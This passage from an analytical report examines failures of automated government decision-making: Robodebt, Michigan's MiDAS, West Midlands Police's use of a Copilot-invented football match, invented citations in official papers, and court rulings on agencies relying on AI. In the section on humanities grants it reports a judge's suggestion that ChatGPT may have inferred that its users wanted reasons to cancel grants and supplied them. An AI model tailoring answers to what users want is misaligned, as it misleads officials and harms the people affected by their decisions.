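These governments may have been pursuing a policy that the software only carried out. Few officials in these cases seem to have accepted a wrong output simply because a computer had produced it. Robodebt's designers had legal advice against averaging before they built the online system. The scheme was a budget measure in a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and in Holmes's view those savings depended on removing compliance officers. In Michigan, the fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from about US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, and legislators used US$10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

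Overreliance plainly does not explain the conduct of some of the people involved, such as an official who knows that a method is legally doubtful and misleads colleagues about it.

But the expected savings depended on a misread output. The department's computers had found 866,857 discrepancies, and planners treated these as overpayments in the national budget, expecting A$1.1 billion from them, or nearly A$1,300 each. Holmes points out that a discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files from each year, which had probably yielded most of the money. The savings never reached the predicted level, and The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The desire for savings gave ministers and officials a reason not to check whether the estimate was realistic.

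A caseworker who accepts a false flag without opening the file has deferred to the system, while an institution overrelies on it by continuing to act on its outputs after people with the power to stop have received good evidence against them, whatever its staff privately believe. Robodebt is the clearest example of institutional overreliance. Human Services learned from tribunal rulings that income averages did not prove debts, but it applied each ruling only to the case in question and kept sending notices to everyone else.

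The departments also handled legal advice differently depending on whether it supported averaging. In 2017 Social Services produced an opinion in favour of averaging that cited no legislation or case law, and showed it to the Ombudsman. It handed over contrary advice from 2014 only when the Ombudsman pressed for it. The unfavourable advice of 2018 remained a draft. In a single official, this would be confirmation bias, but many people handled the advice over several years, and some may have seen only one of the documents.

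Michigan's managers rejected contrary evidence as well, although the record is less clear. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the testimony of Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit. He had recommended against the decision rules for fraud, but his advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell whether it had reached the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, or her predecessor. Moffet-Massey switched off the automatic findings around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. Yet when the federal labour department told her the next month that an automated system must not make such findings, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

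Gilman cites reporting that when judges criticised MiDAS, agency managers complained about them to a senior official in the state's hearing system, who then pressured the judges.

The most obvious deference in the Robodebt record was to people rather than to the automated system. The Ombudsman accepted the departments' assurances and reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers and officials then cited that report to rebut criticism from journalists, welfare groups and a Senate committee. This fits the experiments in which participants trusted a human adviser about as readily as an algorithm.

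Training caseworkers to resist automation bias would have done little for most victims of Robodebt or MiDAS, because no caseworker had looked at their files. Legal changes may not be enough either. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that recent Australian reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such failures.

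### What carries over to newer AI

Robodebt and MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules written by people. Systems that learn from data tend to behave less predictably and inherit its biases, as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) explains. A government that used a language model to examine benefit claims today would not reproduce these failures exactly.

An agency that used a language model could find its errors harder to trace than those caused by averaging. Anyone with a few payslips and a calculator could show that averaging was wrong, and once the government conceded this, it could search for every debt based on an average. If a language model misread 1% of payslips, in a different way each time, the agency would have no single rule to search for and might have to reopen every file. Michigan's agency faced a similar problem because it had to decide case by case whether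 someone had intended to deceive. It finished its review of 62,784 cases two years after it had switched off the automatic findings.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. This would achieve less for a learned model than for a simple rule like Robodebt's. An expert who read Robodebt's rule could have spotted the flaw in minutes, but experts can seldom tell from a learned model's internal numbers why it flagged a particular person.

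Newer AI might have removed the original flaw, which was averaging income to avoid the work of collecting and reading detailed pay records. A model that read payslips accurately could have calculated many people's income for each fortnight, which would have prevented some false debts.

Greater accuracy would not have helped people who never received the letter. Human Services wrote to old addresses, averaged people's income when they did not reply, and sent debt notices that did not explain the calculation. MiDAS posted its questions where many claimants would not see them. An agency could use any of these practices with a very accurate model, and the people affected by its remaining errors would have little chance of correcting them.

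These cases are much less useful for understanding how officials respond to answers that are fluent and plausible but wrong, because Robodebt's planners had removed the reviewing official and MiDAS usually operated without one. A modern system that keeps a reviewer would bring back the risk that the reviewer defers to the system's output. The experiments with caseworkers and chatbots are a better guide to that risk.

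### What inquiries cannot measure

Inquiries follow disasters, so they cannot show how often automated systems fail. The features these three systems shared, such as pressure to recover money and a burden of proof on the claimant, may be just as common in systems that never caused a scandal. To find out, someone would have to investigate a sample of ordinary systems just as thoroughly.

Even the figures for a single scheme don't fully measure its errors. Michigan counted false findings of fraud but not the frauds that MiDAS missed. Australia cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, whether or not the person owed money. Holmes accepts that some did, so not all of the 381,000 people who received refunds had been paid correctly. Other counts of those affected are higher, ranging from about 450,000 in The New Daily to the 526,000 recipients of debt notices in Information Age's *Crude and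 cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

Documents also have limits as evidence. The Australian government gave the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme more than 958,000 of them, and 115 witnesses testified. Direct evidence of what had happened was still so scarce that the commission had to reconstruct much of it from emails and briefings, according to a summary of its report. Hindsight also makes a warning in such records look more prominent than it was to someone handling many other messages. That is a weak excuse for missing the Robodebt warnings, which were repeated and came from lawyers, but it may be a fairer one for managers in less extreme cases.

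HMRC's Child Benefit checks were one such case, and auditors reported on them within about a year of the first rollout.

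## Official inquiries into invented facts from chatbots

Most of the demands from Robodebt and MiDAS went out without anyone reading them first, but many people read the false statements about Maccabi Tel Aviv fans in the West Midlands Police report. An intelligence manager, several senior officers and a group of local agencies all had a chance to question at least some of the statements before the match, and none got the errors corrected.

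Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, sent preliminary findings on the case to the Home Secretary on 14 January 2026. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, followed on 22 February. The police watchdog, the IOPC, opened a separate investigation into individuals' conduct. The three bodies give different accounts of how much AI contributed to the ban.

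### From the first search to the misconduct investigation

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council issues the stadium's safety certificate, and its safety advisory group, which includes the police, advises on the risks. Within the police, a gold commander set the strategy for the match and a silver commander planned the operation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
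| 5 September 2025 | An intelligence manager asks Copilot when Maccabi last played in Britain |
| 17 September | The manager passes on the answer at the first gold meeting |
| 1 October | A chief inspector talks to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 7 October | Police brief the advisory group, and prefer to have no away fans |
| 10 October | The gold commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
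| 16 October | The group advises Aston Villa to give Maccabi fans no tickets |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a written police report that cites the invented match with West Ham |
| 6 November | The match takes place without away fans |
| 1 December | Craig Guildford, the chief constable, denies to MPs that the invented match came from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs "We do not use AI" |
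| 12 January | Guildford writes to the MPs that the match came from Copilot |
| 14 January | Cooke reports, and the Home Secretary says she has no confidence in Guildford |
| Later in January | Guildford retires, and the IOPC announces its investigation |
| 22 February | The Home Affairs Committee reports |
| 29 April | The government responds to the committee |
| 26 August | The IOPC announces that it is investigating the conduct of Guildford and four others |

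### What the invented match did and did not cause

The match entered police planning almost six weeks before the ban. Guildford (2026) wrote to the committee that the intelligence manager had emailed Copilot's answer to the silver commander on the day of the search, and that the answer then went into the commander's plan. Cooke reviewed recordings of the briefings and found that the police had not used the match on 16 October, so it cannot have influenced the advisory group's members that day.

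The sentence about West Ham could still have influenced the commanders who recommended the ban, but it gave only an opponent, a competition and a date, and did not accuse anyone of violence. The police also heard about the match while they were still planning to admit away fans, as Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who later became gold commander, told MPs (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Going by the dates, he was right that nobody could have run that search to justify a ban the force did not yet want.

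The invented match is therefore strong evidence of careless checking, but only weak evidence that AI caused the ban. The other inaccuracies Cooke listed in the report of 24 October were much more relevant to whether the fans were dangerous.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 |
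| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The police had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans had targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
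| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer had lost some hearing |

All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or the fans more threatening. If each error had been equally likely to exaggerate or understate the danger, the chance of all seven exaggerating it would have been less than 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the errors were related and Cooke did not list every inaccuracy, but it suggests that haste alone does not explain the errors. That fits Cooke's finding of confirmation bias.

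### Where the official accounts differ

Cooke linked only the West Ham match to AI. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. The committee does not identify all of these claims, but it says some AI-sourced material was already in the gold commander's letter of 10 October. In that letter, the commander claimed that people had been "thrown into the river" and that the disorder was well organised and aimed at Muslim communities.

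Six days before the advisory group advised against admitting away fans, its chair received a letter containing claims that came partly from an AI search. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their oral briefing on 16 October, but he warned against underestimating the combined effect of the force's actions, including the details in the letter.

Guildford had given MPs a different origin for the Amsterdam claims at the Home Affairs Committee's hearing on 1 December. According to the transcript, he said that Dutch commanders had described attacks on taxi drivers, torn flags and people thrown into the river. Dutch police later disputed much of this. The officer who spoke to the Dutch took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and then threw the notes away. Nobody recorded the call, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

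Both explanations could be partly true. An officer who half-remembered a remark from the call might have taken a similar statement from Copilot as confirmation. Because the evidence is confidential, it is also unclear whether Copilot invented the Amsterdam claims or repeated falsehoods from websites. The committee's phrase "generated by AI" could mean either. The difference matters for prevention because a tool that accurately repeats its sources will still mislead an officer if those sources are wrong.

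The IOPC gives the written report a larger role than Cooke did, saying that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". But the decision was made on 16 October, before the briefing. The IOPC's description fits the meeting on 24 October better, which the chair had promised would be "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The group could have changed its advice that day but did not. If that counts as a second decision, the invented match was part of the evidence for it.

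The police would probably have recommended a ban without Copilot. They preferred one by 7 October, after Dutch officers reportedly said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. They also had intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visitors, and they remembered serious disorder when Legia Warsaw fans came to Birmingham in 2023. The committee could not rule out local political pressure. The AI-sourced claims about Amsterdam may have made the recommendation harder to resist, but the published evidence does not show that they caused it.

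### How the claims got past so many people

An officer looking for Maccabi's last match in Britain rightly began with the national football policing system, but found no record. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs that Maccabi had played in Britain but that the system held no reports of incidents. Paul Kohler, a committee member, suggested that this lack of reports was itself the answer the force needed. It was relevant to the risk assessment and favoured the fans. The force kept looking, however, and Copilot produced a match that had never taken place.

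After that, each officer who received the claim got it from a colleague. By late October it had appeared in an email, a tactical plan and a briefing to senior commanders. This repetition could make the claim look well established, although it all came from a single search. Labelling it "from Copilot, unchecked" would have shown readers where it started.

The force had a procedure that might have prompted someone to check the material. Police distinguish information, which can be anything from a conversation to a web page, from intelligence, which specialists have assessed. Cooke found that some of the material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped to prepare the report. As a result, the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. However, an intelligence manager had run the Copilot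 search, so sending the report through the intelligence team would have helped only if someone else there had checked the original source.

The claims about Amsterdam were easier to catch because the force already had the evidence against them. Cooke says that officers had assessed official Dutch reports, which recorded that the person who ended up in the canal was a Maccabi fan. Accepting the opposite claim meets the definition of overreliance if the claim came from Copilot, but is ordinary carelessness or bias if it came from a misheard conversation.

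The written documents were less accurate than the spoken briefings. Cooke was satisfied that the silver commander's briefing on 7 October was not materially inaccurate, apart from one exaggeration about burning flags. Two days later the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale", and the inaccurate letter arrived the next day. The briefing of 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors. After the decision drew public criticism, the chair asked for a full written report, which contained the most errors.

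The police had already stated their preference, so each request for better justification, normally a safeguard, gave them a reason to look for supporting material. The committee concluded that the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to seek justification afterwards, which gave the police a chance to "further harden their evidence". The group could have asked for evidence against the recommendation, or for the Dutch reports themselves.

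The police heard from too few people who might have disagreed. They consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, whose representative warned them that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jewish community. They did not consult local Jewish representatives until after they had recommended the ban. They also spoke to no police force outside the Netherlands, although Maccabi had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. More sources could have challenged the view of the fans that made the other errors believable, though they would not have directly exposed the West Ham match as invented.

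### Three explanations for one match

At the first hearing, Guildford said the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was responsible. At the second, he said an officer had searched Google after finding nothing in the police system. Karen Bradley, the committee's chair, asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function. Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. O'Hara also told MPs that AI had not been used.

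Guildford's letter of 15 January gives a possible reason for the confusion. A football officer had searched Google, and the intelligence manager had separately asked Copilot. Guildford said he learned of the second search on 9 January, three days after the hearing. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it but found a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Others in the force knew about Copilot by 6 January, and MPs had asked about AI five weeks earlier.

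Guildford passed on an explanation from others without establishing where it came from, a mistake similar to the one his officers had made with the match. A chief constable cannot repeat every search, but he could have asked to see the search history before testifying to Parliament about it.

The statement that the force did not use AI was also doubtful. On 17 September, the day the intelligence manager briefed commanders about the match, an ethics panel asked the force how it would control access to Copilot. According to The Jewish Chronicle, an assistant chief constable answered that a policy already covered access and permitted uses. The force was still working out what training it needed, and because of the cost, it would give the tool only to office-based support staff, not to frontline officers. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the Copilot search was unauthorised. A written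 policy therefore existed at the time, but it did not prevent the search or the use of its result.

The Jewish Chronicle reports that Guildford's successor, acting chief constable Scott Green, switched off Copilot across the force until guidelines were in place. This was a reasonable emergency measure, but it offers limited protection. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their ordinary results, so an officer may rely on AI without opening a chatbot. A rule requiring an original source for every factual claim would apply to both chatbots and search summaries.

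The government's reply, published as the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026), focused on how public bodies handle risky matches. The Cabinet Office is preparing guidance to help advisory groups challenge the evidence they receive. Stronger challenge could have exposed the exaggerations about Amsterdam, which contradicted public documents. Ministers are considering a special category for matches of national significance, but declined for now to create a formal route for referring difficult decisions upwards. According to Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026), the Home Secretary had told MPs in January that making sure police AI tools were accurate was "a matter of legitimate concern", and promised to say more in a policy paper on police reform.

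In August the IOPC said there were indications that Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct. It is investigating two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to help keep it out of briefings. No other allegation mentions AI. The IOPC suspects Guildford of failing to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report, and the other allegations concern accuracy, supervision, balance and the handling of sensitive material. None of the allegations is proven, and the IOPC stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

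### Invented sources in other official papers

Other governments have published papers that cited nonexistent works, and similar citations have appeared in US health grant notices and in court filings. These errors are easier to identify than the ones in Birmingham because anyone with the reference list can look for the sources.

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment in April 2026. The news site News24 reported that some of the academic works the draft cited did not exist. Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, withdrew the draft later that month and said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checks. The policy was not yet in force, so the damage was mainly to the government's credibility and timetable.

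In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte on the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt litigation. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. If so, the invented sources seem to have contributed little to the conclusions they appeared to support.

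The Norwegian municipality of Tromsø came closer to using invented research in a decision that would directly affect families. In early 2025 its administration proposed closing schools and supported the plan with a paper on the research evidence. In March, journalists could not find 11 of the paper's 18 sources. The municipality's chief executive apologised and admitted that staff had used AI. The plan was still out for consultation and elected councillors had not voted on it, so the municipality was able to put it on hold.

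Outsiders found the errors in all three papers, which were public. The police report was never meant for publication, and its problems emerged after someone leaked it and *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about its contents. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent documents with public reference lists. Internal briefings, case notes and confidential assessments are much less likely to reach a reader with the time and a reason to check them for invented facts.

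Timing also made a difference. South Africa and Tromsø could withdraw their papers because they had published them before deciding. In Birmingham, the written evidence followed the decision, and the football match took place 17 days before the newspaper published its questions. The inquiries could therefore correct the record only after the fans had missed the match.

### How often chatbots still invent things

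The models of late 2026 invent facts or sources at rates that vary with how obscure the question is, whether the model can search, and whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information. Tests from 2024 and 2025 show how much these conditions matter, although their percentages are for older systems.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions without web access. The older model answered 24% of the questions correctly and the newer one 22%. The older model got 75% wrong and the newer one 26%, mainly because the newer one declined to answer about half. OpenAI argues that common tests encourage guessing, since a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does.

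Access to search reduces chatbots' errors but does not eliminate them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The tools gave false or wrongly supported answers 17% to 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieved documents. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test of about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems, including invented details, in 20%.

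Reviewers should look for different errors when a model can search the web. A model without search may cite a book that does not exist, which a reviewer can discover in a minute by checking a library catalogue. With search, the more likely error is a link to a real page that does not support the claim. This takes longer to catch because someone has to read the page, and a busy official may assume from the working link that reading it is unnecessary.

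Even a low error rate makes at least one error likely in a long enough document. If each reference a model wrote had an independent 1% chance of being invented, a paper with 20 references would have an 18% chance of containing at least one invented reference, and a paper with 100 would have a 63% chance. An official who has used the model for several short tasks without a problem could reasonably conclude that it is reliable, and then publish a long report that contains an invented source.

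### Inventions that suit the writer's case

Language models tend to produce details that are typical of their subject. An invented study therefore has a plausible title and credible authors, and an invented football match has a real opponent and a possible date. A reader who looks for something odd may find nothing, so catching these errors requires checking claims that look normal. People are least inclined to do that when a claim supports what they already think.

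Selective checking can also turn random errors into a biased report. Suppose a chatbot gives an official 20 claims about a group of fans, ten suggesting that they are dangerous and ten suggesting that they are not. Two claims on each side are false. The official believes the fans are dangerous, so he or she checks 80% of the reassuring claims but only 10% of the alarming ones. On average, the checks remove 1.6 of the two false reassurances and 0.2 of the two false alarms, leaving 0.4 false reassurances and 1.8 false alarms in the final report, even though the chatbot's errors were evenly split.

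The official in this example may feel thorough after checking nine claims and finding nearly two errors. A supervisor who asks only whether someone checked the report will get a truthful yes. The supervisor would do better to ask which claims were checked, and could choose a few at random or start with those that most strongly support the recommendation.

The wording of a request can introduce bias even earlier. An official who asks a chatbot for examples of violence by a club's fans will get a different answer from one who asks what happened at a match and who was responsible. The experiment with Dutch police officers suggests that bias can also enter when officials read the answer, since the officers trusted a system more when it recommended what they expected.

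In the Birmingham case, the reversed canal story was probably harder for the police to notice than the invented West Ham match. Anyone could disprove the match with a fixture list, whatever they thought of the fans. The claim that Maccabi supporters had thrown people into the water distorted a real event and matched what the commanders already feared. To correct it, an officer had to doubt a convenient story enough to reread the Dutch reports the force already had.

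## What courts have ruled when public bodies relied on AI

A court hearing a challenge to a public decision rules on whether the decision was lawful, whereas an inquiry can examine why officials believed a false claim. A claimant can therefore often win in court without proving that anyone relied too heavily on AI. No general rule of administrative law specifically forbids overreliance, so claimants who allege it have to show that it led to a defect judges already recognise, such as a decision that the responsible official never really made, or one based on false facts.

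### Judgment handed to a machine

An official who follows a score uncritically may fetter their discretion or in effect delegate the decision to the company that made the software. Zerilli and colleagues explain that British law prohibits such delegation unless the statute allows it expressly or by implication. The delegation argument is probably stronger if the company chose the cut-off for a high-risk score. If the agency chose it, the company has given advice but not decided who gets a benefit.

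Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970) for the rule against fettering. In that English case, the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal. The housing minister could give the objection great weight, but he had to decide for himself whether to make an exception. An official who refuses every application with a high risk score makes the same mistake.

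The Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that judges may consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, but may not let it determine the sentence. Eric Loomis lost his appeal, partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. An appeal court cannot easily test that claim, because it reviews a single sentence and has no comparison group like the one in the Dane County trial.

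Overreliance is easier to challenge when the claimant can identify something the official overlooked. If an official ignored a medical report because a score did not take it into account, the claimant can point to the report, and the court need not ask why the official missed it. Kazim and Tomlinson contrast this with a triage system in which every case flagged as high risk ends in an adverse decision. To decide whether officials had become too dependent on the flags, a court would need detailed records of how often officials departed from them, which the government may not have collected, let alone published. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

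### When a score counts as the decision

People can also challenge decisions under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation could once answer such a complaint simply by saying that a member of staff had approved the decision, so it was not solely automated.

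The EU Court of Justice made that answer much weaker in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency cited trade secrecy and explained its method only in outline. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

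The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA would owe them no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

Whether Article 22 applies can therefore depend on how staff use a score. Two benefits agencies, for example, could buy the same risk score and adopt the same policy of human review. Caseworkers at the first investigate each low score and often reach a different conclusion, while those at the second refuse almost everyone with a low score. Only the second agency is likely to fall under Article 22's prohibition. It would then need one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented,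 or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A public body will usually need such a law.

The court did not define "strongly" as a percentage. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. Poland's job centres, where clerks almost never changed a profile, look similar. But a high rate of agreement does not always mean that officials relied on the recommendation. In Dane County, commissioners usually made the recommended decision even without seeing the recommendation. An agency could also try to avoid Article 22 by telling staff to overturn a few scores for show, which would add errors without getting staff to use their own judgment.

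The test measures reliance, whether or not it is justified. Article 22 covers a lender that follows a very accurate score every time, but may not cover an official who accepts one badly wrong score and questions the rest. The judgment partly answers Ruschemeier's objection that the law overlooks decisions in which a human takes some part. It has limits for public bodies because the case concerned a private lender, national courts have to decide how much influence a particular score had, and a separate EU directive covers police work on crime.

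### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to scholars, museums and other organisations, worth over $100 million. In May 2026 the New York federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case shows in unusual detail how officials used a chatbot, because they had to testify about it under oath.

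President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each recent grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting body, then took over. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grants or the humanities.

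Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

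| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Digitising Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI |
| An edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| A whaling museum's new pavilion | It would be an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| A history of plastics in American cities | The plastics industry influenced municipal officials |
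| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | They would recognise the veterans' contributions |

Even a museum's new heating system counted as related to DEI.

Some of these answers are clearly poor, such as the one about plastics, but others may be fair answers to a bad question. The whaling museum's own description mentioned an "inclusive" experience, so the project did relate slightly to inclusion, which was enough for a yes when the question was whether it related "at all". A better model might have given the same answer. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is possible, but ChatGPT sometimes answered no, and the breadth of the question could explain many of the yeses.

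Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which implies that someone reviewed them. But neither he nor the government's lawyers could name any grant that he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason for calling it DEI.

NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, did spot errors. He emailed Fox on 1 April to say that funding should continue wherever the stated reason showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Nobody had told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Training McDonald to resist automation bias would not have helped, because he had noticed the problem but lacked the power to fix it.

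### Whose classifications they were

The government's lawyers argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. She held that when the government adopts AI classifications in an official action, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

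Under that reasoning, a public body is responsible for an AI output it adopts, whether or not the official believed it. It therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its staff were deceived by a fluent answer or never looked at it. Fox's testimony made the point easier to decide because he defended some of the answers. He agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, was DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

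McMahon found against the government on three grounds, none of which depended on ChatGPT being wrong. The most basic was that DOGE had no authority over NEH grants. Congress gave the power to award them to the NEH's chair, who acts with the advice of a council of private citizens. But DOGE chose the grants to cancel, wrote the letters and sent them under McDonald's name, which McMahon called "a fig leaf". This was a plain case of improper transfer of a decision, although the power went to other people and only through them to software.

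The cancellations also violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because DOGE had picked out grants for the views they seemed to express and for their association with the Biden administration. McMahon wrote that this finding did not depend on whether the classifications were coherent. A more accurate classifier would have spared the Boston Pops, but it would also have identified the disfavoured viewpoints more reliably, and the remaining cancellations would have been just as unconstitutional.

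Her third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination. The evidence was ChatGPT's own answers, hundreds of which gave race, sex, religion or a similar trait as the reason a project counted as DEI. ChatGPT classified the discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read about war, because that project "focuses on veterans". Fox had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from using race in this way.

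Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations. She is a trial judge, so other courts may find her reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### Overreliance or a wanted result

DOGE seems to have wanted to cancel most of the grants before it asked ChatGPT about them. Fox had already searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day they first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million still to pay, which he said could "presumably be clawed back", and McDonald understood that the aim was a clean slate.

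The outcome fits that aim. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, a cancellation rate of roughly 97%. It had classed 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI but cancelled the other 420 or so without that classification, so a grant could lose its funding even if ChatGPT answered no. There is little sign that Fox and Cavanaugh were willing to accept either answer, as officials who rely on a system should be.

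But the individual answers do look like overreliance. Someone who only wanted a respectable excuse would probably have deleted the explanation about plastics, which was bound to embarrass the government if it became public. When McDonald was shown several of the explanations during his testimony, he could see at once that they made no sense. Most likely, DOGE chose the tool to reach a result it already wanted, then trusted the tool so much that it didn't read the reasons it gave. It made no legal difference whether DOGE was using ChatGPT as an excuse or trusting it too much, because McMahon did not have to decide what Fox believed about ChatGPT's accuracy.

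### Studies that nobody could find

In *Hennepin County v. HHS*, the stated reasons of the US health department (HHS) cited research that seemed not to exist. Congress provided $101 million in 2026 for HHS grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Three-quarters of the money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective.

On 23 June 2026 HHS invited applications under new conditions. Programmes had to teach sexual abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. Three days later it terminated nearly all the existing grants. Two counties and two nonprofit organisations sued.

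The invitations cited seven articles. Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers behind Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), told the court that she could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five appeared to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

Judge Christopher Cooper accepted the point in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), writing that HHS had cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support its claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred AI use from the pattern of errors. The opinion mentions no chatbot records or testimony about who compiled the references, whereas a spreadsheet preserved Fox's questions and ChatGPT's answers. Cooper also ruled quickly on a preliminary request, before HHS had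 produced its full file, and warned that his tentative conclusions might change. HHS barely defended the policy on its merits, so nobody had yet tested the evidence against the policy.

The citations take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion, and Cooper had several other reasons to think the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the American term for a decision that is unreasonable or inadequately explained.

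| Problem with the policy | Cooper's provisional view |
|---|---|
| Programmes must not "normalize" teenage sexual activity | HHS never defined the term, so providers could not know how to comply |
| All programmes must teach abstinence | HHS ignored evidence that teaching only abstinence generally does not work |
| All programmes must teach body literacy | HHS gave no good reason, and admitted that standards for it barely existed |
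| HHS dropped its own review of which programmes work | It did not acknowledge or explain the change |

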